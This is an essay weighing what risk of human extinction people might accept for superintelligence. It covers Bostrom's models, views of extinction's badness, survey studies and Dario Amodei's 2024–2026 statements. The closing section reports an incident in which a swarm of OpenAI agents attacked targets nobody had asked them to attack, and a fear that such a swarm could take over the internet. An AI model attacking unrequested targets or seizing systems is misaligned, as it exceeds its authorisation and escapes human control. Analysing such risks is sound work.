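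| How the 100 people face death | Each person's risk | Number of deaths | Average of deaths squared | Loss per person on Fleurbaey's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person dies | 100% for one, none for the rest | 1 | 1 | 0.80 years |
| One person dies by lot | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.80 years |
| Separate risks | 1% | Usually 0 to 3 | 2 | 0.79 years |
| One shared risk | 1% | 0 or 100 | 100 | 0.40 years |

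The method gives the same score to choosing a victim directly and choosing one by lottery, which is what Diamond objected to. Fleurbaey (2006) looks for ways to account for fair chances while still focusing on outcomes. One possibility is to count being denied a fair chance as something that makes a person's life worse.

According to Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, only criteria of this type avoid serious drawbacks of other approaches. They follow people's prospects beforehand when the risk creates no inequality, and judge by results when the final distribution is already known. If a launch is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, everyone might still favour it in the hope of surviving. But the planner knows that nearly all of them will die, and so has a reason not to rely on their agreement. The planner lacks this reason if everyone lives or dies together, because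 the planner then knows nothing about the result that they don't.

With square roots, the 97 per cent chance of extinction is still worth 42 years to each person under this method, while the certain loss of 97 per cent of people is worth (0.03 × √1,400)², or about 1.3 years. Concern for equality of outcomes makes the certain loss much worse than the gamble, which reverses the reader's order. A launch that is certain to kill 80 per cent of people is still acceptable under this method, which suggests that the horror most of us feel isn't only about inequality. A greater dislike of inequality would rule out such a launch, but it would not change the 97 per cent limit on a shared risk.

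### What living people want to last

The remaining way to avoid Harsanyi's result is to deny that people care only about their own survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody in that world dies early, so there is no loss in a model that counts only years of life. Scheffler thinks that people would still be deeply distressed and lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue work that might take 50 years, and many people might see less point in art, scholarship or having a home.

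He observes that we live fairly calmly with the knowledge that everyone now alive will die, but are horrified by the thought of nobody coming after us. He concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own. He also thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Extinction would end friendships, jokes, songs and family celebrations, as well as the lives of the people who enjoyed them.

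People want humanity to continue, not just to believe that it will, so a failed launch would go against what they want even if it killed everyone before they had time to despair. Similarly, parents who hope their children will outlive them don't get what they want if the whole family dies in its sleep. Häggström complains that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

Suppose each living person values humanity's survival as much as *L* more years of their own life. If they never launch, each has 40 years plus *L*. If they launch, they have a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years plus *L*. Launching is better when

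x < 1,360/(1,400 + L)

Someone who took Scheffler's comparison literally, and valued humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years, would still accept a 94 per cent risk of extinction because the potential gain is so large.

This settles footnote 21 more simply than the reader's argument does. At a 97 per cent risk, the launch gives each person only two more expected years of life. Anyone who values humanity's survival at more than about two years of their own life should therefore refuse it, whatever they think of inequality. Humanity would survive the certain loss of 97 per cent of people, so valuing its survival is no reason to refuse that. The objection to that loss has to come from the harm to the people who die.

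To rank the two launches, we have to weigh both concerns. On Fleurbaey's method with square roots, the gamble is worse if we value humanity's survival at more than about 42 years, and the certain loss is worse if we value it at less. So the reader's "slight" preference for future generations breaks the tie only if we ignore inequality.

All of this is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. If people want humanity to survive, their utilities depend on whether others die with them, and so does the sum of those utilities. In the world of 100, a shared 1 per cent risk takes an expected 1 per cent of *L* from each person, while separate risks take practically none of it. Population size also cancels out, as it did in Jones's model, because each person has both their own years and humanity's survival at stake.

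### Value that nobody has to want

Most people would think the end of humanity a loss even if the last generation didn't mind. Frick's claim that humanity has final value can explain this. In the same way, a cathedral may be worth keeping even if everyone in the town has stopped caring about it.

Humanity will die out some day whatever we do. The philosopher James Lenman asked in 2002 why it should be better for this to happen later. He finds it hard to give a reason that doesn't depend on the point of view of a particular generation. A longer history would contain more people, but that is a reason only for someone who thinks the number of people matters. He also doesn't think that human history has a natural plot that an early ending would spoil. He does think we have reasons to delay extinction, but they come from our position as a generation with its own children, hopes and attachments.

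If Lenman is right, the value of humanity's survival can't be proportional to how long humanity would last, as the value of future lives is on the total view. Frick's idea can be compatible with this. Someone who loves a cathedral will oppose knocking it down this year without believing that its standing for 2,000 years is twice as good as its standing for 1,000. Its final value is then mainly a reason not to destroy it, and less a guide to how long it should stand.

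Other philosophers point to projects that humanity hasn't finished, such as achieving world peace, ending poverty and finding a complete scientific theory of the universe. Early extinction would leave them unfinished forever, which is a reason to prefer later extinction to sooner, at least until the projects are complete. But this reason doesn't always favour caution. If people have a 90 per cent chance of finishing a project without superintelligence, and are certain to finish it with superintelligence if they survive, the project by itself justifies at most a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If they have only a 10 per cent chance without superintelligence, the same reasoning justifies a risk of up to 90 per cent.

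We may also owe something to the dead. Earlier generations built institutions, planted forests and fought wars partly for people they would never meet. The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would be left to remember them. Roughly 100 billion people have died so far. If humanity's survival were worth ten years of life to each of them, the total would be 125 years for every person now alive, which would lower the acceptable risk from 97 to 89 per cent.

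That sum may misrepresent the idea. A trustee who bets a family's fortune at good odds does wrong even if the bet pays off, because the money wasn't the trustee's to gamble. If we hold civilisation in trust for the dead and the unborn, we may have no right to risk it to lengthen our own lives. But the same duty would require us to protect civilisation from other dangers, and refusing to build superintelligence might leave it less safe.

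Another argument is that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons, so morality would vanish with us. An AI that could act for moral reasons might preserve morality, even if it had killed everyone.

Cremer and Kemp accept that duties between generations, or the wish for a virtuous civilisation, can explain why non-utilitarians should care about extinction, but they deny that such reasons show the far future should take priority over the present. This seems right, because Lenman's reasons and the debt to the dead both count against ending humanity today, but neither becomes a million times stronger if humanity could last a million times longer.

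### Three views of being extinct

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted views about extinction by separating the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing. Nearly everyone agrees that dying out would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People disagree about whether extinction itself makes a catastrophe any better or worse.

*Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only in so far as the manner of dying out is bad. One example is Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, on which a voluntary end to childbearing is not objectionable. On these views, an AI killing all eight billion people would still be the worst possible disaster, because no other disaster could have as many victims. Torres holds a qualified version of this view and still favours strong efforts to prevent extinction. People tend to feel a thousand deaths much less than a thousand times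 as strongly as one, so even those who consider only the victims may underestimate how much extinction would harm them.

On *further-loss views*, the badness jumps when the last person dies. The total view, Frick's final value, and the arguments from unfinished projects and from the dead all imply such a jump, though of very different sizes. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, but saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy.

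*Pro-extinction views* hold that things would be better with no humans left. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and some environmentalists think that other species would be better off without us. Most people with such views want humanity to die out by choosing not to have children, and they condemn killing anyone. One fringe group, the Gaia Liberation Front, has called for deliberately exterminating humanity.

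| View | Effect of the last death | Which of the two launches is worse | Highest acceptable risk, if success means 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | None beyond that death | Neither, or the certain loss if inequality and grief count | 97% |
| Further loss | A great additional loss | The chance of extinction, if the loss is large enough | Anything from 97% to almost zero |
| Pro-extinction, with a ban on killing | An improvement | Both are wrong | Zero |
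| Pro-extinction, without a ban on killing | An improvement | The certain loss, because it leaves survivors | Up to 100% |

The 97 per cent figure for equivalence views comes from adding up undiscounted years. A 3 per cent discount rate lowers it to 44 per cent, and giving priority to people who could lose a normal lifespan may lower it further. All these figures depend only on how the launch affects people alive now.

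The manner of extinction could matter more than such figures suggest. Torres points out that people who knew the world was ending could not console themselves, as people do in other disasters, with the thought that life would go on. But if such despair were as bad for each person as losing ten good years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent. The despair matters much more when people have little to gain. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the same despair would lower the acceptable risk from 33 to 29 per cent.

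Most pro-extinctionists have two reasons to reject the launch. Failure would kill people against their will, and success would probably make humanity last longer. Someone who saw no moral bar to killing, and who thought the harm of humanity's continued existence outweighed the good of 40 years of life for everyone, would prefer even certain extinction to never launching.

People on different sides of this classification can also seem to agree when they don't. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Torres notes that, under such a definition, humanity might count as surviving even if an AI killed every human being. Someone who accepted that definition would regard a failed launch as a terrible massacre, but wouldn't necessarily see the further loss from extinction.

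### Lowering the limit or forbidding the gamble

Placing any finite value on humanity's survival lowers the acceptable risk, but not to zero. The table shows how quickly the acceptable risk falls as that value rises. The last column is for a case in which, without superintelligence, humanity has a 5 per cent chance of dying out from some other cause after everyone now alive has died, and a successful launch would remove this danger.

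| Value of humanity's survival to each living person | Acceptable risk if humanity is otherwise safe | Acceptable risk with a 5% danger that success would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 97% |
| 40 years | 94% | 95% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 51% |
| 10,000 years | 12% | 16% |
| 1 million years | 0.14% | 5.1% |

As the value grows, the second column falls towards zero but the third falls only to 5 per cent. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would still launch if launching made survival more likely. Bostrom makes the related argument that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. This argument would support a high limit only if the other dangers were also high and humanity couldn't reduce them more safely.

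Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that maximising expected utility limits what a planner may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that the limit is lower for less probable catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would destroy everything of value, it is worth giving up at most 1 per cent of that value to prevent it. Some people find this too little when humanity's existence is at stake.

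One option is to treat extinction as infinitely bad. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* finds that, under some results from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences, society values catastrophes this way even when no individual does. The paper calls this counterintuitive. An infinite penalty would forbid a launch that raised the total risk of extinction by one in a trillion, even if it cured every disease. It would also require a launch that lowered the total risk by one in a trillion, even if it left everyone in misery.

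The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a stricter rule, which forbids ever making humanity's existence a stake in a wager. The rule restricts what we may do, so it forbids gambling with extinction even to avoid a larger gamble. This fits the idea that we hold civilisation in trust. But almost any powerful technology has some tiny chance of ending humanity, so a rule that forbade all such chances would forbid nearly everything. A defender therefore needs to say how small a chance is too small to count as a wager. That means accepting some risk of extinction, though the defender may set the limit thousands of times lower than the one in Bostrom's models and refuse to raise it for a larger benefit.

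If the launch can be delayed, even moderate concern for humanity's survival makes it worth waiting much longer. In Bostrom's original timing model, with an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, people who consider only their own years of life should wait 9.4 years and launch at a 19 per cent risk. If each of them also values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, and nothing else threatens it, they should wait 17 years, until the risk is 8 per cent. If each values it as much as 10,000 years, they should wait 35 years and launch at a risk of just over 1 per cent. In the model, more than half of the people who chose to wait 35 years would die before the launch, most of them believing that humanity's survival was worth more than the centuries they had given up.

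## What experiments and surveys show people think

In the timing model, how long people should wait for a safer launch depends on how many years of their own lives humanity's survival is worth to them. Researchers cannot infer that number from past behaviour, because nobody has faced the choice. Psychologists have instead asked people to compare imagined catastrophes, to rank extinction against other problems and to judge worlds containing different numbers of happy and unhappy people.

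### Parfit's comparison as a survey question

Parfit predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of humanity than between that war and one that killed everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and peace with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make the survivors' recovery more plausible.

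Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that a fifth of humanity survives, and the death of everyone. In the basic version, 83 per cent of the British sample ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Only people who gave this ranking were asked the main question, which was whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third was greater. This excluded anyone who thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive.

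Schubert and colleagues count a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they choose the second difference. Some participants saw one of four variations instead of the basic version. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras, a species whose disappearance would hardly affect people. In the second, it left 80 or 100 per cent of humanity unable to have children but killed nobody. In the third, it killed people as in the basic version, but the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. In the fourth, if anyone survived, humanity would recover and live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

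| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors reach utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The figures are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, and the result for the basic version matches Parfit's prediction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims. Killing the last 20 per cent therefore seems a smaller step than killing the first 80 per cent. They expected people to feel less strongly for zebras than for humans, and less strongly about infertility than about death. More people gave weight to the end of the species in both the zebra and infertility versions.

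The zebra result may not be due only to weaker sympathy. Most of us already think of zebras as a species to conserve and couldn't name an individual one, so participants may have judged them by a different standard, closer to Frick's idea of final value. Sympathy for the dying can't explain everything either. Nobody dies in the sterilisation version, yet 71 per cent of the Americans still thought the first step was worse, and the difference from the basic version was small enough to be chance. People would answer this way if they just counted how many suffer a harm, whatever the harm is.

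The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the long run until someone mentioned it. But telling people to consider long-term consequences also hints at the answer the researchers have in mind. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and six in ten of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

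In the version in the last row, humanity gets utopia without having to risk anything for it, so believing in a wonderful future may make people more cautious. If a dangerous technology were the only way to get there, the same belief would be a reason to gamble, as it was for the planner who would risk an ordinary future for one a thousand times as good.

The answers are also weaker evidence than they seem of how much risk people would accept. Suppose everyone has 40 years left and values humanity's survival as much as *L* more years of life. If 80 per cent of people die, the average loss is 32 years per person. If the rest die too, the average loss grows by eight years plus *L*. This second loss is greater than the first only if *L* is more than 24 years, or more than 39 with Parfit's 99 per cent. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, an *L* of 24 years lowers the acceptable risk only from 97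 to about 95.5 per cent, so two people who answer the survey question differently may accept almost the same risk. And if two people both call extinction uniquely bad, one may value humanity's survival at 25 years and the other at a million, which would lead them to accept very different risks.

Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people through social media groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. All 71 named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who reached the main question found extinction uniquely bad. Among the general public, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were slightly more likely to find it uniquely bad. That may mean that reflection favours Parfit's view, or only that people who score well differ in education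 and other ways.

### How likely, and how urgent

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 2,147 people for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. All the participants were American except for 143 in China. In the three studies that included the question, 66 to 70 per cent thought that extinction in the next century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The reasons that people endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, that it would break our duty to protect future generations, and that it would be painful for those who died. Only the last of these is about the victims, so people endorse collectivist reasons when they see them on a list, even though most don't use them to answer Parfit's question.

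In a survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before reducing the risk became "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answer was 30 per cent, and 71 per cent of participants gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. Yet 63 per cent separately agreed that reducing the risk should already be the very highest priority, so at least a third of participants must have given both answers.

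People readily agree that a problem is urgent when it is the only one they are shown. When another 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But in 2019 Schubert and colleagues had found that 183 Americans leaned towards funding work on extinction over areas such as education and health care. That question compared extinction with the rest of government as a group, and people may find it easier to give lower priority to "other areas" than to hospitals.

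Ranking health care first is defensible for someone who counts only deaths. A 5 per cent risk of extinction over a century, with eight billion people alive, amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year. About 62 million people die each year now. Health care can't prevent all of those deaths, but it would need to prevent only a small share of them to save as many lives as removing the extinction risk would. The comparison changes on the total view, which also counts the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

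Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. In expected deaths, a 9.5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people still equals the certain loss of 760 such cities. But the lower threshold made no difference when participants chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on schools, hospitals or housing.

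In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. They practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption, and 85 per cent got at least two of three exercises right. The lesson didn't change their priorities, but it lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction. The median estimate was 5 per cent among those who took the lesson and 12 per cent among those who didn't. The researchers had expected the training to make people more concerned, but afterwards the share of people whose estimate fell below their own threshold for action was higher, at 77 per cent instead of 61.

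People's estimates of extinction risk are not firm beliefs, since fifteen minutes of arithmetic can more than halve them. Other surveys also suggest this. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that several studies Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, produced median estimates for the next 50 years ranging from 0.00001 per cent to 1 per cent, a 100,000-fold difference. This matters most for the total view, which could set the limit on acceptable risk at one in several hundred thousand if the future is long enough. If people can't reliably distinguish such a risk from one in a hundred, a survey can't establish whether they would accept it.

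Polls about AI show the same gap between what people believe and what they prioritise. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, because a voter who ranks the cost of living and health care first may still care about extinction, or may doubt that voting can do anything about it.

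Who answers can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before it began, they put the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity at 50.5 per cent on average. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2 per cent and the median was 5 per cent. The two surveys also differed in date and format, but people who attend a discussion of AI risk are more worried than most to begin with. Polls on internet forums and open votes on websites also attract people who are already interested in the subject, so they are poor evidence of what the public thinks.

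### The United States and China

Psychologists often treat the United States as an individualist culture and China as a collectivist one. Coleman and colleagues predicted that people in China would give lower estimates of extinction risk than people in the United States, citing earlier work suggesting that collectivist societies worry less about technology and are more optimistic about the future.

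| | American sample | Chinese sample |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| Median estimate of the risk this century | 5% | 15% |
| Median risk at which it should be the top priority | 30% | 40% |

The Chinese estimate was higher, but neither difference in medians was statistically significant. The samples were small, with 185 Americans and 143 Chinese, and the researchers recruited them through different online panels seven months apart. The Americans estimated the risk for the next 100 years and the Chinese for this century, a shorter period. The surveys could easily have missed a real difference between the countries.

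Even a clear difference between the two countries wouldn't have shown that collectivism makes people cautious, because the countries also differ in politics, income and news coverage, and the researchers don't report how collectivist each participant was. Estimates of extinction risk also don't show how cautious people are, since someone can think extinction very likely and still be willing to take the risk. The question about priorities comes closer to measuring caution, and the Chinese median on that question was, if anything, slightly less cautious.

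### Happy people, unhappy people and new people

Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes also depends on the value of the lives that would have followed. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues studied this in nine experiments with 5,776 people (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022). In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what share would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

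Because torture may be more intense than falling in love, Caviola and colleagues told participants in a later experiment that the happiness and unhappiness were both mild and equally strong, so that an hour of each would cancel out for the person who felt them. People still wanted about 62 per cent of the population to be happy. But 37 per cent of participants, including some who answered a version about single lives, thought 50 or 51 per cent was enough, as would a utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally.

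In the other version, everyone in the world had the same mixture of good and bad times, and participants said how much of each life had to be happy. They wanted 75 per cent when the feelings were extreme and 60 per cent when they were mild, almost the same shares as before. The average participant seems to judge a world where a quarter of the people are always miserable much as they judge one where everyone is miserable a quarter of the time. This is surprising given Rawls's objection that utilitarians treat everybody's lives as stages of a single life. But participants were asked only whether each world was worth having. They could agree that both are and still object to making some people miserable for the sake of the rest.

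A three-to-one weighting would not make many people prefer extinction. In Karnofsky's gamble, humanity, if it survives, has a 99 per cent chance of flourishing and a 1 per cent chance of an equally large dystopia. If people weigh chances as they weigh shares of a population, the good future counts for 99 and the bad one for three. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another study in which people on average wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. At that ratio, Karnofsky's gamble would be just worth refusing. The figure needs caution because the group campaigns for giving priority to preventing suffering, and because a few enormous answers can dominate an average of ratios. Still, creating a world is more drastic than judging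 one that already exists, and people may well demand better odds for it.

Two studies found little support for the asymmetry, the view that adding miserable lives is bad but adding happy ones is neutral. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and to rate the effect of adding one person on a scale where 4 meant no change. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1. The two shifts were about equally large, although the researchers had expected the unhappy person to matter more. The economist Dean Spears asked participants about a couple considering another child. Nearly three-quarters thought that both a happy life and a miserable one would be relevant to the couple's decision, and 15 per cent thought that only a miserable one would be.

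A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about the research by Caviola and colleagues, doubted that participants had considered only the new person's welfare. The reader thought people find this hard to do, and may call a happy child good because of the joy it brings the parents. One of the study's results supports this doubt. Participants gave a score of 4.2 to adding someone whose life was exactly neutral, a small but statistically clear improvement, so they may have been counting something other than that person's welfare. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the evaluator Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in the finding because he expects people's views to change with the options they are given. He thinks more of them might accept the asymmetry if it let them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

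Even if the result is sound, a score of 5.1 shows only that people give an extra happy life some weight, not how much. If the future is long enough, even a tiny weight justifies the 50-year wait in the earlier example. No seven-point scale could distinguish someone who gives future lives that tiny weight from someone who gives them equal weight.

People are also inconsistent about whether total or average welfare matters. Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred populations with more total welfare, but also those with higher average welfare. Participants even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else, because that raised the average. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. In another of Spears's studies, 46 per cent thought a larger population was better than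 a smaller one if everyone had an excellent life, but 35 per cent did if the lives were merely good. Some of his participants mentioned overpopulation, so they may have been imagining a crowded Earth where the promised good lives would not last.

Alongside these concerns, people seem to want humanity to last. In the conference poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small humanity that lasted a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. Someone who cared only about total welfare would be indifferent between the two if they contained the same number of equally good lives. The result fits Scheffler's claim that we want the things we value to continue, and fits less well with the suggestion, drawn from Lenman, that a longer history is no better in itself.

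People often reach Parfit's conclusion about the non-identity problem without following his argument. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) asked 763 readers of the online magazine Aeon how to protect babies from the Zika virus, which can damage the brain before birth. Mosquito control would protect children couples were going to have anyway, while contraception would let couples wait until the danger passed and have different children. Most readers preferred mosquito control, but two-thirds of those who did said the identity of the children hadn't influenced them. In one thought experiment, most readers also said it would be wrong and harmful to leave future people with worse lives, even if no particular person would be worse off. Doolabh and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the problem, although half of the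 sample had a graduate degree and 47 per cent had studied philosophy at university.

### Trading years and risking them

Health researchers have long asked people to make trades involving their own lives. In a *time trade-off*, people say how many years of life they would give up to have excellent health. In a *standard gamble*, they say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure. The gamble looks more like the decision about superintelligence, but *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out that neither method measures only how people value health. Answers to the gamble depend partly on how people feel about risk, and answers to the trade-off depend partly on how they feel about the future.

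The study of hospital patients that Bostrom cites, *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), used the time trade-off in interviews with 414 patients at four American medical centres. On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was worth 9.7 months in excellent health, but their answers varied widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41 per cent would not give up any time for excellent health, although fewer than a third of the patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. Another 6 per cent would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a year in their current health.

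If these patients treated a lost month and a chance of death alike, we could use their answers to calculate the risk of death they would accept. Someone who values a year in poor health at 9.7 healthy months would accept up to a 19 per cent chance of dying at once for a year in excellent health. With the diminishing returns that Bostrom uses, the figure is 15 per cent. The 41 per cent who refused to give up any time would accept no risk. But the researchers never offered them this gamble, and many people who won't give up a month for better health agree to surgery that might kill them.

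The answers also concern trading time for better health, whereas most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from extra years. People who value their remaining time highly would lose more from a failed launch but also gain more from a successful one, so their reluctance to trade time away could make them either more cautious or bolder. The sample also wasn't typical of old people. The researchers excluded hospice patients and those admitted for short stays, and they could interview only people who understood the task.

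Tsevat thinks people adapt to illnesses they once would have considered unbearable. If so, young people may underestimate what they would lose by dying at 85, and therefore their own stake in avoiding an early catastrophe. They may also expect old age, which superintelligence is supposed to save them from, to be worse than it is.

*Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* recorded the reasons Australian adults gave as they made similar choices. Those who wanted to keep their years cited time with loved ones, the value of life itself and the hope of a medical breakthrough. The hope of a breakthrough resembles the argument for waiting on a smaller scale, since a person who stays alive can still benefit from later discoveries. Almost half of the participants said or implied that they could endure very poor health for a while but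 not indefinitely, with limits ranging from three months to two years. For them, extra years in a bad enough condition would be harmful, as they would be in a world where everyone lived a long life under permanent tyranny.

### Accepting a risk on everyone's behalf

Caviola and colleagues distinguish between judging that one world is better than another and judging that someone may bring it about. An earlier pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman suggests that these judgements can differ widely. They asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would be enough. Fourteen people are far too few to represent the public, but their refusal is hard to reconcile with the three-to-one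 ratio that people accept when they only evaluate a world. Launching superintelligence resembles pressing the button because someone has to choose to do it.

These answers had no consequences for anyone. Caviola and colleagues paid participants in their first experiment 35 cents to judge when a world containing both torture and bliss is worth having. By contrast, economists estimate the value of a life from choices in which people had their own money or safety at stake.

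None of the surveys described above measured what chance of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Coleman's American participants would put extinction ahead of poverty and health care if its probability were 30 per cent, but this does not show what risk they would accept. A person can refuse to run a 1 per cent risk for any benefit and still think that governments have more urgent things to do than reduce it.

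A pollster could instead ask whether anyone should build superintelligence before it is proven safe. Support for waiting would not show that people give weight to future generations, because someone who considers only their own years of life may also prefer to wait, though not until the technology is proven safe. To learn whether the public is more cautious than such a person, the pollster would have to tell respondents what people would lose with each further year of delay and ask whether they still want to wait.

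The survey question would also have to specify how much people stand to gain and whether the chance will come again. In Bostrom's models, those details alone can move the acceptable risk from 97 per cent to below 20 per cent. If a survey omitted them, people who agree entirely about how bad extinction would be could give very different answers.

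## What AI developers and their critics say and do

A few executives are deciding how fast to build AI without waiting for such a survey, and some have said publicly whose welfare they are considering. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has explained his position at length, and it has changed considerably since 2024.

### From curing disease to slowing down

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, curing most diseases, lengthening lives and helping poor countries grow. On that timetable, most people now alive would benefit.

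By January 2026 he was writing mainly about the dangers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He also described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that would "test who we are as a species", a phrase about humanity as a whole.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared the most advanced models to aircraft and medicines, and wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe ones. He thought AI might later threaten humanity itself, not just public safety, but that stricter rules could wait until then. He also asked regulators to approve AI-designed drugs faster. Faster approval would help sick people sooner with little or no extra risk of extinction, so people who disagree about how fast to build AI could support it.

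In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the whole industry to slow down, using a phrase he links to a July letter from AI company employees. He still began with the interests of people alive today, writing that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

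He also thought researchers could now make better use of extra time. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI in 2023 was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

In Bostrom's original timing model, with an initial risk of 20 per cent, people who count only their own years of life should launch at once if safety research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, but wait 2.6 years if it removes 50 per cent. So someone who has only ever cared about people now alive could have opposed a pause in 2023 and asked for one of a year or two in 2026 without changing their moral view.

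### The price of a delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), reports that he wanted to protect the model better against theft and align its behaviour more closely with human values. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next, and Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

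If AI is delayed, some people will die of diseases it would soon have cured, a harm that his father's death illustrates. We can put an upper limit on this harm by assuming that each day of delay postpones the cures by a day, and that the cures would have given 1,400 more years of life to everyone who dies in the meantime. With 170,000 deaths a day, we can then calculate how much a delay of a given length would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

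| Delay | Deaths from all causes meanwhile | Reduction needed, counting people alive now | Reduction needed on the total view, with 10¹⁷ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 percentage points | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.09 points | 1 in 800 million |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.19 points | 1 in 370 million |
| Two years | 124 million | 1.6 points | 1 in 46 million |

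The true loss is smaller, because AI would not have saved everyone, and medical researchers can keep using existing models during a slowdown. If two more years would reduce the risk as much as Amodei hopes, both views support taking them. We therefore can't tell from his request whether he gives any weight to future generations.

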